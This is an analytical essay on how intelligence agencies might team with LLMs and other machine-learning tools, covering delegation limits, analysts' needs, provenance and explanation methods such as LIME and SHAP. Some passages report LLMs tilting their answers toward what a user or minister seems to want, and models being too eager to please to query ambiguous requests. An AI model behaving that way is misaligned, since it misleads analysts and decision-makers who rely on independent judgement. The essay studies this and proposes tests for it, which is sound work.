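| Delegate | Works through all the reports and returns a finding on whether there are enough ships for an invasion | The analyst sets the task and the LLM chooses the steps | The analyst, for the finding and a sample of the steps | The analyst, her agency and whoever authorised the delegation |
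| Teammate | Works on the assessment all week, questions its premises and takes on or hands back tasks | Both, with the final decision left to the analyst | Each checks the other | The analyst and her agency |

The last column hardly changes. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, hold that people are ultimately accountable for how a system performs, and must therefore be able to stop it, redirect it or take over. But the share of the work that the analyst has seen herself does change. She could defend every line of a translation she had checked, but defending a delegate's finding may mean defending steps she never looked at.

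Giving a machine more autonomy does not necessarily make it more of a teammate. Rickli and colleagues place human-machine relations on a scale from tool to team and expect machines to need more autonomy as they move towards teaming. But Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, rate teaming as high in collaboration and only low to medium in autonomy, and use a separate term for teams with highly autonomous machines. The island case supports treating autonomy and teaming separately. An LLM that works alone overnight needs more autonomy than one that consults the analyst every hour, but the second is closer to being a teammate.

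### From tool to partner in three phases

Some people in the intelligence profession expect machines to move through these arrangements as they improve. A retired CIA officer and two strategists in the agency's digital directorate describe three phases in *Emergent Intelligence*, an essay in the CIA's journal (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025). In the first, AI automates repetitive work, while officers oversee the systems and verify their outputs. In the second, it becomes a collaborator, and officers guide the development of hypotheses and plan scenarios with it. In the third, it is a strategic partner that monitors events and develops strategies, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

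Their best argument is that the traditional intelligence cycle is too slow for today's volume of data. If human-AI teams collected, analysed and disseminated at the same time, the analyst could revise her judgement on the island within minutes of a ship leaving port. An agency that kept AI as a tool might lose to a rival that did not. CIA leaders have similar ambitions. Michael Ellis has called AI a future "autonomous mission partner", according to Defense One, though The Decoder reported that he also said people would keep making the important decisions.

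Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals depend on substantial advances in AI. They do not propose a test that a system should pass before an agency moves from one phase to the next, so an agency could say it had entered the second phase because it had bought new software. They also want AI in that phase to "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which needs more care than they give it. If cloud hides the port for two days, an estimate of how many ships were there may help the analyst, but she must be able to tell it from a sighting. British standards require her to separate information from assumption.

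The third phase would change the purpose of the work as well as the division of labour. In the essay, AI would detect and exploit opportunities to influence an adversary, as part of teams that can act within their mission without referring decisions to superiors. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that this risks blurring the line between analysis and policy or operational advocacy. For example, if the team assessing the island also designed a campaign to deter the invasion, it would be judging its own success when the minister asked whether the threat had fallen.

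An agency designing for this view would need to build shared, constantly updated data stores and train officers in data science as well as analysis. To meet Russo's objection, it could also separate the system that proposes interventions from the one that assesses their effects, and put different people in charge of each.

### A model that shapes the question

A researcher in the American intelligence community argued in June 2026 that generative AI may already take part in analysts' reasoning, whether or not anyone has decided to treat it as a partner. In her view, models now suggest hypotheses, set out options and summarise evidence, so they influence how analysts frame a problem before anyone reaches a conclusion, and they can do so again at every round of drafting. Because their prose sounds authoritative, an analyst who is short of time may accept it uncritically. She concludes that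 agencies must govern this influence as well as check the models' output.

The Iraq case, where the question assumed that the weapons existed, is good evidence for the first premise, that framing affects conclusions. An LLM could narrow the island question in the same way by offering three explanations for the gathering ships: an invasion, an exercise and a bluff. The analyst could check every sentence against the reports and find no mistake, yet never consider a blockade. This is the strongest part of the argument, because checking a draft for errors will not reveal a hypothesis missing from it.

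The argument comes without measurements of how often this happens, which depends partly on how the analyst works. If she writes down her own explanations before opening the LLM, its list can add to hers, but if she starts with its list, she may never write her own.

The researcher calls generative AI the intelligence community's first cognitive technology. This is hard to reconcile with the theory she relies on, which holds that thinking is distributed across people, objects and their surroundings. On that theory, a search engine that ranks reports, or a form with a box for "most likely outcome", already takes part in analysis. LLMs differ from these tools in that they contribute more and their contributions are more easily mistaken for a colleague's.

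She also claims that AI cannot think, and notes that an LLM asked whether it can reason will respond that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. That response is poor evidence, because a model's description of itself reflects its training and may be wrong. It is also contradicted by work that Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* as early as December 2023. They used FunSearch, a system in which an LLM writes programs and an automatic checker scores them, on the cap set problem, the problem of how many points one can choose in a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger set than mathematicians had, which was new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

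If thinking requires human intuition and feeling, as some of her remarks suggest, such results don't settle whether models think. They also don't show that a model can predict what a foreign leader will decide, and no automatic checker can score such a prediction in advance. But her conclusion doesn't depend on whether models think. A model can influence how an analyst frames a question either way, and a more capable model is likely to be more persuasive.

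She is partly right that current rules are not equipped for this. The analytic standards already require a record of methods, but they leave open whether it should include prompts. She proposes that agencies record the prompts and distinguish the model's contributions from the analyst's. She also wants formal ways to dissent, audits after failures and the use of several models to keep analysts from converging on one answer. Using several models may protect less than she hopes if they were trained on much the same text, because all of them could leave out the blockade. It would be safer to have a colleague who has not seen the models' answers look for missing explanations.

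### The machine as delegate

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Decision-makers can't attend another government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they delegate gathering and interpreting information to an intelligence service. On this view, an LLM adds a link to an existing chain, in which the minister relies on the service, the service on the analyst, and the analyst on the model for part of her work. This view is attractive because agencies already know how to rely on work they can't repeat. They set its terms, limit access to secrets and inspect the results.

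Tomašev and colleagues stress that delegation assigns authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a job. An analyst can give an LLM authority to act, but she remains accountable for how it uses that authority. Her agency can withdraw the model but can't discipline it, and an inquiry into a failed warning would call her and her managers.

Careful limits make this bearable. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on how to authorise AI agents, starts from a legal scheme with three parties: the delegator who assigns a duty, the delegate who performs it and the obligee who is entitled to the result. In the island case these are the analyst, the LLM and, at one remove, the minister. The paper then distinguishes several kinds of limit:

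- With scoped delegation, the LLM might read shipping reports but not informants' files.
- With conditional delegation, its access might last only while the assessment is open.
- A limit on depth restricts how far it can pass work on to other agents.
- With group delegation, several people have to approve, so one hurried analyst couldn't authorise a sensitive search alone.

Which parts to delegate depends largely on two properties that Tomašev and colleagues describe: verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility, or how far its effects can be undone. The analyst can delegate the count of landing craft in a satellite image because she can recount them herself. Nobody can confirm within the week whether the foreign leader has decided to invade, so delegating that judgement would require far more trust in the model. A faulty draft is easy to correct, but once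 a report is released, a minister may act on it before a correction arrives. This favours delegating puzzles and leaving both the mystery and the decision to release the assessment to people.

Longer chains also increase the risk that an ambiguous request goes unquestioned. Organisation theorists say that subordinates have a zone of indifference, a range of instructions they carry out without examining them. Suppose the analyst asks for "evidence of invasion preparations", and the LLM passes the request to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third. Each does as instructed, and none of them looks for signs of a military exercise. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query ambiguous requests, though they warn that a model's tendency to please may make it less likely to do so.

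The CIA's plan for officers to manage teams of AI agents depends on how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptable error rate. That number is likely to vary with the task. An officer might supervise twenty agents that count ships but only one or two that interpret a leader's speeches.

### The machine as a trained animal

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque, autonomous systems should see themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind or predict everything it will do. But the dog has had rigorous training, the handler knows its habits and can often sense when it is likely to misbehave, and nobody doubts who is responsible if it bites someone. Training also affects how a dog does a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch bolts after the object, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner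 is safe.

The model is useful for intelligence work because it explains how people can work well with a system they don't fully understand, and it keeps responsibility with a person. Wood prefers it to the popular image of the centaur, a single creature that is half man and half horse, because an autonomous system can act apart from its user. He expects people eventually to regard such systems as collaborators, but he starts by comparing them to animals to remind people that the systems are independent and unpredictable.

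Wood developed the analogy with dogs and their handlers mainly for military systems, and it is weaker for intelligence analysis. A handler usually sees at once that the dog has gone the wrong way, while the analyst may not learn for months whether the LLM misjudged the ships. Without that feedback, analysts can become overconfident in an LLM as they get used to it. A dog may also show that it is tired or distracted, but an LLM can be just as fluent when it is wrong. And if the supplier replaces the model, the analyst has to work with an unfamiliar system under the same name. Wood accepts that familiarity with a system doesn't directly enable people to predict its behavior, and that they also need some technical knowledge.

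An agency that adopted this view would train analysts with the model they will use, on past cases with known outcomes, so that they could learn from its mistakes how it tends to behave. It would announce each change of model and repeat the training afterward. It would also name the handler for each task and give that person the power to stop the system.

### The case against calling it a team

Rickli and colleagues report that some experts think only people can form a team and want to stop using human terms for relations with machines. The case for dropping these terms is that a team member shares the goal and is accountable for their part in reaching it. An LLM has no career or reputation at stake in the island assessment, and nobody can hold it to account if the warning fails. Calling it a teammate may encourage people to assign it some of the blame, and less to those who chose it and approved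 its work.

Loose definitions of teaming strengthen the case against calling machines team members. The British Ministry of Defence has described human-machine teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. Rickli and colleagues point out that this would cover a drone operator who uses image recognition to find a target, even though the software doesn't share the operator's understanding of the situation or take on new roles as the situation changes. If every use of a clever machine counts as teaming, the term no longer distinguishes working with a teammate from using a tool.

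They nevertheless apply the concept only to machines that can communicate in both directions, adapt and share an understanding of the task. A human factors specialist they interviewed saw little need to judge machines by the standards of human teams, because machines are inherently different. McDermott and colleagues use a practical test, in which true teaming means that person and machine perform better together than either would alone, which only experiments can establish.

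An LLM can therefore be a member of a team in a limited sense. It can take on a role, respond to direction and challenge the analyst's reasoning, but it cannot take responsibility, and its commitment to the shared goal is uncertain. Designers who ignore Klein's requirements because "it's only a tool" will build something that hides conflicts in the evidence. The sceptics are right that organisations should not treat an LLM as a colleague in job titles or lines of accountability. Their claim that calling it a team member makes people feel less responsible needs evidence, and changing the term would not help an analyst who has no time to check the work.

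Sceptics would have designers give the LLM narrow functions and an impersonal interface, without a human name or a first-person voice. It would return a table of reports for and against each explanation of the ships, with links to the originals, and the analyst would write the judgement. The assessment would name the people who wrote and approved it, and list the LLM among the methods.

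## What analysts say they need from machine learning tools

An agency has to decide what to build into and around a machine learning system, whether it treats the system as a teammate or a tool. Several research teams have studied what analysts need, some by asking them directly and others by asking how they work. The analysts' answers agree on many points, but the groups were small, and most of the studies predate the general use of LLMs.

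### Who the researchers asked

The central British study is *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* by Knack, Carter and Babuta, published in December 2022 by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its recommendations include how to explain a system to its users and how to take account of the law. UKAuthority's news summary, *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, describes the method only as consultations with stakeholders. The recommendations are therefore best read as informed advice, not as a measure of how many analysts want each one.

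Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked people in American intelligence to recall an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI system at work. Twenty-nine people described 30 such incidents. Explainability and performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same incidents and found 27 cases in which other people's dealings with the system had changed the participant's trust in it. An advantage of this method is that participants describe real events instead of giving opinions about an imaginary tool. But people remember striking events better than ordinary ones, and an incident that raised someone's trust may not have been a good reason to trust the system.

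Two other teams asked analysts mainly about their work. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), interviewed six experienced analysts from the UK's Defence Intelligence for 30 to 45 minutes each. Each analyst talked through one memorable task from start to finish and later checked the researchers' diagram of it. The researchers, not the analysts, then worked out what a helpful system would look like.

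Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, interviewed 16 people with six months to 26 years of experience as analysts. They were helping to design a daily report that software would tailor to each analyst. They chose to ask what prompts a piece of work, what it produces and whom the analyst talks to along the way, rather than what features people wanted. They took notes but did not record the interviews, and they call their findings preliminary.

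More recent work is closer to today's systems. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines how the US Air Force combines intelligence from several sources to find and track targets. For *VisPile* (2025), six US intelligence analysts each spent an hour trying a tool that combined an LLM with a knowledge graph, which maps the people, places and things in a set of documents and the links between them.

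Interviews with six or 16 people can reveal a need that designers overlooked, but they can't establish how common it is. The volunteers may also be unusual. Block and colleagues recruited theirs through flyers and personal approaches at a laboratory that develops technology for analysts, where people are probably more interested in new tools than the average analyst.

Together, the studies support eight requirements: fit with existing work, provenance, performance information suited to the user's expertise, a known record on similar tasks, a way to question or correct the output, a role in design and testing, data science support, and legal authority.

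### Fitting into the working day

Some of the analysts Block and colleagues interviewed got their work through emails and formal requests. Others sometimes had to drop their plans for the day when a colleague walked up with an emergency. The analysts repeatedly said they had too much to read. Finished reports sometimes "died" in a database because the people who needed them never received or noticed a notification, and it often took a phone call to fix this. The analysts work in a small community, so many of them know what their colleagues are interested in and call them when something relevant appears.

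A tool that ranks reports by their text leaves out this knowledge. If it replaced the phone calls, analysts might miss more than before, even with an excellent ranking. Block and colleagues conclude that a daily report has to adapt to many ways of working and support the informal conversations. They often heard that every analyst works differently, but they also found that people who insisted on their own methods had a good deal in common.

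Tools that fit how analysts already work also save them time. Warren and colleagues advise the Air Force to respect "tool fatigue", the weariness of people who keep having to learn new software. They want commanders to be selective and favour tools that fit existing workflows, which also reduces the need for training. A user quoted in MITRE's *ELATE* (2024), a list of questions for developers, spent hours a day combing through reports in a system that made relevant information hard to find, and so used it less often. The poor interface also kept this user from regaining trust after an earlier incident with the system. Another user complained that a new system only partly supported the markers they relied on elsewhere and did not strictly follow Boolean logic, the rules for combining search terms with "and", "or" and "not". Analysts who have spent years learning to write precise searches get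 little benefit from that skill if the software reinterprets their searches.

A tool can fit existing practice too closely, though. Some reports now sit unused in databases, and a tool that fitted existing practice perfectly would not change that. Warren and colleagues expect the Air Force to need disruptive AI later, and recommend starting with less disruptive systems to prepare for it. The requirement that tools fit existing practice therefore seems best read as a limit on how much change an agency should impose at once, not as a reason to keep a bad process.

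### Tracing the output to its sources

Analysts may have to defend an assessment long after they wrote it. Four of the six analysts Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed described keeping an audit trail back to the source reports. One wanted to be able to explain a judgement if somebody came back to ask about it "a month later, or 3 years later". By then the agency may have replaced the model, and running the same question again could produce a different answer. Analysts therefore need to have each claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it, when they use the claim.

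Provenance also helps analysts find what a system has missed. For the MITRE list, *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) interviewed eight more users of AI, four of them in defence and intelligence. They added 29 cases from earlier research and 30 from a public database of AI incidents, and drew 53 separate items from the whole collection. One interviewee said a new version of a system angered many users because it no longer showed the raw data. They had relied on small signals in that data to notice things the AI had missed.

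The analysts needed to see the raw data the system had not flagged, because the problem was events that produced no alert. A link from each alert to its source would not have helped. Showing all the raw data all the time would defeat the purpose of the system, so Dorton and Stanley ask developers how they might keep it available when users need it and hidden when they don't.

### Knowing how well the tool works

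*Trustable AI*, an early account of the naval part of Dorton and Harper's research, includes an incident that a participant described to them. While an American aircraft carrier was training off Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft, and the officer in charge nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that such an aircraft could not be there. The software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. That may be a reasonable setting for a warning system, but the sailor didn't know about it and thought the software had identified the aircraft. The sailors on watch took nearly half the deployment to regain the officer's trust.

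The early account covers nine naval incidents. People gained trust in four of them and lost it in five. The researchers found that explainability was a factor in eight. They defined it broadly, as how far someone can understand what the system is doing, why and how, so the people in those eight incidents didn't necessarily want explanations on the screen. Some mainly needed to know where the system tended to fail. For example, a signals intelligence collector knew that his system was good at alerting him to something worth a look but poor at identifying it. He used it for alerts, allowed for its weakness at identification, and was happy with it. Warren and colleagues similarly advise analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors.

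The information has to suit its recipient. According to UKAuthority, the Turing researchers found that technical work on explaining ML concentrates on mathematics, and they recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. They also wanted a standard vocabulary for discussing ML. Knack said it was difficult to present the right amount of technical information about a model's performance for users to maintain an appropriate level of trust. For the sailor on the carrier, one plain sentence about the setting would have been enough. A data scientist deciding whether to change the setting would need to know how many real threats and false alarms each option would produce.

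Analysts also want to know how the tool has performed on tasks like theirs, though they don't expect it to be perfect. Errors and false alarms contributed to three of the five losses of trust in the naval incidents, but nobody mentioned predictability, and one participant said that submarine warfare means dealing with ambiguous information. Usefulness was a factor in six of the nine incidents. One all-source analyst called a tool essential to the job, while another lost trust in a different tool after learning that its makers had based it on bad assumptions.

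People often had little evidence for judging a tool's record. An endorsement contributed in two of the four incidents in which trust rose. In one, a newcomer had some trust in a tool before using it because a team they trusted already used it. Endorsements are a sensible way to choose what to try first, but a team may use a poor tool out of habit. In Dorton's analysis, four changes in trust followed from what people outside the system said about its output. In one of these, another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. This confirmation is better evidence than an endorsement, but it shows only that the tool was right once.

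A longer record of a tool's performance is only as accurate as the answers used to score it. In seven of Dorton's 27 cases, participants gained or lost trust because of the people who supplied or labelled the system's data. One said that annotators had to make a judgement and could not answer "no" or "I don't know", and that developers trained the model on the results without knowing the true answers. If such annotators mislabel 10 messages in every 100, a tool that agrees with every label will score 100 per cent and still be wrong about those 10. An agency that publishes a tool's record should therefore also state who decided the correct answers and how sure they were.

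### Questioning the tool and helping to build it

Analysts challenge each other's work. One analyst whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed would appoint a colleague as devil's advocate and review any claim that did not survive. The researchers suggest that analysts should be able to challenge a system in the same way. An analyst could dispute a hypothesis, correct the system's assumption about a source's credibility, or add a line of inquiry it had left out. This matters because analysts often know things that aren't in the data, and a system that only returns a result gives them no way to add that knowledge.

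Corrections should also reach the people who maintain the system. One of Dorton's participants lost trust because he had no way to give the developers feedback and could only commiserate with colleagues in his branch. But somebody needs to review corrections before the system learns from them. Dorton's participants complained that annotators varied in quality, and analysts who correct outputs in a hurry will vary too. If one of them wrongly marks a set of messages as irrelevant, an automatic update could hide similar messages from everyone else.

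The most common theme in Dorton's analysis, found in ten of the 27 cases, was whether end users or subject experts had helped develop the system. Participants gained trust when they knew this had happened and lost it when they knew it hadn't. One participant said a system's developers "knew the math behind it" but couldn't translate it for the users. The Turing researchers recommended including analysts in prototyping and testing both the models and their user interfaces.

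Analysts' involvement in developing a tool matters because much of what they know is hard to write down as a specification. One of Hepenstal's analysts compared the work to that of a family doctor, who decides whether something needs investigating. Reading reports daily had taught the analysts what normal looked like. Developers who have not seen analysts make such decisions will struggle to say which messages a triage tool should treat as relevant. Involvement also carries a risk, because analysts may trust a tool more when they know colleagues helped develop it, whether or not those colleagues improved it. Analysts who take part should be able to report that the tool does not work, with some prospect that the agency will act on what they report.

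### Technical support and legal authority

The Turing researchers also recommended offering data science to analysts as a support service. An analyst may notice that messages about missile parts have become rare but not know why. The smugglers may have stopped or changed their vocabulary, or someone may have changed the tool's settings. A data scientist can find out which happened in an afternoon, and the answer changes what the analyst should conclude. The interviews offer only slight support for this need. In one of Dorton's cases, a participant trusted a system largely because he could "yell across the hallway" and get quick answers and fixes.

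The requirement for legal authority is based on the Turing report, which says that effective adoption has to take account of existing policies and practices, including legal authorisations. An agency may hold intercepted messages that the law allows it to search for some purposes but not others. If a new tool makes it easy to search everything at once, an analyst who doesn't know which searches are authorised may break the law unintentionally or avoid a useful tool out of caution. Unlike the other seven requirements, this one doesn't concern the quality of the tool's output, so a tool could meet all the others and the analyst could still be barred from using it.

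### Triage and the final assessment

The same eight requirements apply when a tool sorts messages and when it helps to write the assessment, but they call for different things.

| Requirement | In triage | In the final assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with existing work | Results arrive in the queue the analyst already reads | Drafts arrive in a form that reviewers can check |
| Provenance | Links to the originals, and access to what the tool passed over | The report behind each sentence, with any translation or summary in between |
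| Performance information | How much relevant material the tool misses at its present setting | Which kinds of statement the tool tends to get wrong |
| Known record | Results on many past messages with reliable labels | Results on the smaller steps, and on the few comparable past cases |
| Way to question or correct | Change the setting or mark a message as wrongly ranked | Reject a premise or add an explanation, and see which conclusions change |
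| Part in design and testing | Analysts define what counts as relevant | Analysts and reviewers define what the tool may draft |
| Data science support | Someone to find out why the results have changed | Someone to establish what the system drew on |
| Legal authority | Permission to search the material for this purpose | Permission to use and share what the search found |

In triage, the tool makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and the analyst reads the original messages it selects. She can tolerate individual errors if the tool's overall record is good, and she worries most about the messages she never sees. An explanation of why the tool selected a message is of limited use, since she will read the message anyway.

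For the final assessment, a tool's track record helps less because there are few comparable cases, and provenance and the ability to challenge the reasoning matter more. *VisPile* and the naval incidents suggest that users make this kind of distinction themselves. One analyst in *VisPile* trusted the LLM more than a person to find information in a large dataset, and the signals collector trusted his system to raise an alert but not to identify what it had found.

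*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, makes a similar distinction between kinds of system. It treats evidence of reliability as an adequate basis for trusting a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles. It treats generative AI used for intelligence analysis as a different challenge, because much of what such a system would draft concerns mysteries, which have no definite answer, rather than puzzles, which do.

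### What analysts ask for and what they use

Analysts don't always use the features they ask for. All six analysts in *VisPile* had major concerns about trusting and understanding the LLM and the knowledge graph, and one said that trust was never there at the start. Yet in their hour with the tool, they mainly tried the functions that saved them from reading. One praised its many "features for not reading documents". Many also used the tool to explore alternative hypotheses quickly, which is closer to what the analytic standards require. Nobody's assessment depended on the result, so they may have experimented more than they would at work.

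Research on other kinds of analyst has reached similar conclusions. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) reports a study of people who analyse material such as interview transcripts. Most participants judged an LLM's output by whether the results seemed meaningful and good, and did not examine its reasoning. Only those who knew the limitations of LLMs valued detailed rationales, and even they preferred to go directly to the data. The people who would use the finished analysis, however, wanted results that somebody could justify and verify.

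An agency should not leave out provenance to save money, even if analysts praise it but rarely use it, because reviewers also need it, as does an inquiry held years later. The study of qualitative analysis recommends building in evidence and transparency even if users rarely consult them. Nor should an agency decide on the other requirements from analysts' wishes alone, since these are good evidence of what will get in analysts' way but weaker evidence of what will keep them from error.

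The wish to avoid reading also conflicts with what Hepenstal and colleagues learned about expertise. In a draft of their paper, they consider a system that extracts names and other details from reports and puts them into a database, so that analysts no longer have to read the reports. Analysts would lose the sense of what is normal that lets them spot something unusual, even though the system would appear to save effort. The researchers suggest presenting the extracted data visually, in a way that still lets analysts build up background knowledge.

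### What LLMs add to the list

Dorton, Hepenstal and Block did their interviews before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Turing report appeared within weeks of it. Their participants were mostly thinking of systems that detect, classify or search, rather than systems that write.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, argues that intelligence is more than a high-stakes version of ordinary LLM use. It identifies where the core tendencies of LLMs diverge from the needs of intelligence and proposes design principles to reduce the effects. A platform built to try out these principles autonomously monitors the social network X and analyses geopolitical events in real time. The design of the surrounding system affected the LLM's performance, which supports the view that an agency should test the whole system and not just the model. The platform was weak at handling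 adversarial content and at producing analysis, both of which are serious weaknesses in intelligence work. A single student project can't show that better-funded systems share them, but it gives agencies reason to test for them.

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, says that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable data, whereas any question worth an intelligence analyst's time comes with incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory fragments. An LLM that summarises ten consistent news reports well may do badly with ten informants' reports that contradict each other, so its known record should also cover work with conflicting reports.

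LLMs may also lean towards the answer their user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested whether hints about the desired outcome would move 14 leading LLMs away from a known correct answer when they analysed data. The models most likely to be right without hints were often the most easily swayed by them. An agency that chose a model by its scores on ordinary benchmarks could therefore end up with one that is more easily swayed. The experiment used the kind of data analysis done in management research, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so agencies would have to repeat it on their own systems and material.

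An analyst could easily test whether an LLM's answers change to suit a minister's views. If she were studying a possible invasion of an island, she could ask how many landing craft the reports mention, first in neutral terms, then adding that the minister expects an invasion, and then adding that he doubts it. The three answers should be the same. If she asked instead how likely an invasion is, she would have no correct answer to compare them with, but a judgement that changed with the minister's stated view would fail the British standard of independence, whether or not an invasion followed.

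Agencies are still working out what to require of LLMs. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, Michael Ellis of the CIA has said that analysts there are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI's contributions. Records of those experiments would be more useful than further interviews about hypothetical tools, because they would show which sources analysts open, which drafts they reject and which errors they miss.

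## Explanations an analyst can use

An analyst who asks why a tool flagged a message may want to know how the model computed its output, why the output is likely to be true, or where the information came from. Designers call the answers to all three questions "explanations", but an answer to one is a poor substitute for an answer to another. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that LLM explanations usually give reasons why an answer is right, and these may not reflect how the model arrived at it.

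### One flagged message

Suppose an analyst is looking for smuggled missile parts, and a triage tool gives a score of 0.80 to an intercepted message that reads, in English, "The valves reach the port on Tuesday."

An explanation of how the classifier computed its score might show that "valves" and "port" raised the score and that "Tuesday" made no difference. The analyst can use this to judge whether the classifier responds to relevant words, but not whether these valves were for a missile. If "Tuesday" had raised the score, because the smugglers in the training data happened to meet on Tuesdays, she would have reason to doubt the classifier's other scores too.

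To judge that, she needs evidence about the world. The sender may work for a freight company that has carried missile parts before, or a customs record may list valves of a type used in rocket engines. She can weigh this against an innocent explanation, such as a new water plant. Her assessment depends on this kind of explanation, which a classifier trained only on the words of messages can't supply.

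The message's provenance might show that a machine translated it and that the original word can mean either "valves" or "taps". A linguist could work out which was meant in a minute, and the answer might end the inquiry. The account of the computation would not have revealed the ambiguity, because the classifier only processed the English text.

### How LIME and SHAP work

Feature-attribution methods explain a computation by dividing a score among the features of the input, which here are words. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, can do this without access to the inside of the classifier. They change the message and observe how the score changes. Suppose only two words in the message affect the score:

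| Words left in the message | Classifier's score |
|---|---|
| "valves" and "port" | 0.80 |
| "valves" only | 0.30 |
| "port" only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes altered copies of the message by deleting words and has the classifier score each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each word present. If a copy missing one word counts half as much as the original, and a copy missing both counts a quarter as much, the best formula starts at −0.08 and adds 0.47 for "valves" and 0.37 for "port". This gives the full message 0.76, close to the real score of 0.80. It gives a message with neither word a negative score, which is impossible, but the formula is only meant to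 describe how the classifier behaves near this one message.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each word contributes. "Valves" adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes after "port", so its share is 0.40. "Port" adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its share is 0.30. These shares and the 0.10 that the message scores without either word add up to exactly 0.80, the score with both words. A message of 20 words has more than a million combinations of words, so both methods usually work from samples or use shortcuts.

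The analyst normally sees only a bar for each word. Seeing that SHAP gives "valves" 0.40, she might expect a message containing only that word to score 0.50, but it scores 0.30. More than half of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80 comes from the two words appearing together, which neither bar shows. The size of a correctly calculated bar also depends on the method. LIME gives "valves" 0.47 and SHAP gives it 0.40 for the same classifier and message.

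The bars also don't explain why a word matters. In *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) warn that people may mistake the correlations such systems depend on for causes. They argue that a display showing traders which features set off each stock-market alert can't be an explanation by itself, because the trader can't question the beliefs behind the alert and the display is meant to prompt further investigation. A data scientist may get more out of LIME or SHAP than an analyst does. By running either on a thousand flagged messages, she could discover that the classifier responds to a date stamp, which nobody would notice from a single message.

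### Explanation as a conversation

*Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2021) starts from how people explain things to each other. The British study was written for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the UK's security and intelligence agencies partly fund. Baber, McCormick and Apperly define explanation as the process of establishing and maintaining common ground, the shared understanding that Klein and colleagues say any team needs. The two sides have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why.

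The framework has three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together, a belief is a reason why they do, and a policy justifies the belief and connects it to action. Baber and colleagues illustrate their version of the framework with a training exercise for intelligence analysts, in which reports mention boxes of "machine parts", boxes of "electricals" and shoeboxes of white powder. An analyst who notices that the boxes travel by the same yacht and van has found a cluster. Her belief might be that all the boxes contain the powder and the other descriptions are a cover. The belief could justify a policy of sending any recovered boxes for forensic tests. A colleague might accept the cluster but dispute the belief, which they could not do if the explanation only listed features.

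Such arguments are central to the framework. The person receiving an explanation should be able to dispute the features, propose another reason for them, or ask what would change if one were absent. Baber and colleagues found that AI systems mostly present results for users to accept, and that researchers had paid less attention to how users might challenge those results. Under CREST's guidelines, explanations should include relevant causes and features, suit their audience, be interactive and, where necessary, help people to act. With the flagged message, an interactive tool would let the analyst replace "valves" with "taps" and see what happened to the score.

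The guidelines are sensible, but they rest more on theory and examples than on tests of whether analysts who follow them make better judgements. An earlier experiment that Baber and colleagues describe suggests that letting people compare their reasoning with a machine's may not be enough. Participants managing road traffic gave their own answer and reasons, saw a computer's answer beside them, and could then change theirs. They often failed to notice when the computer was referring to a different slip road or had misread a graph. The researchers consider this a particular problem when a computer is right more than 80% of the time, because users have to check its advice more closely than if it were always right or usually wrong.

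### Two tools tried with analysts

Pan, a question-answering tool for criminal investigations, explains its searches rather than a score. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed the prototype after interviewing analysts. Pan answers a question with a network graph of people, phones and organisations, and can also describe the goal and limits of each search step. For example, if an analyst asks how two people are connected, Pan looks for the shortest path between them but searches no more than three links away.

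Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested these descriptions with 10 analysts from the British police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. The analysts had to work out who owned a phone involved in an illegal gun sale. All 10 saw the graphs, but only five had access to the descriptions. One of those five first assumed that if Pan found no path, none existed, then read the description and said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." Every analyst without the descriptions misunderstood the search in some way. One of them dismissed a woman in the case as a red herring after overlooking links that the search had not covered.

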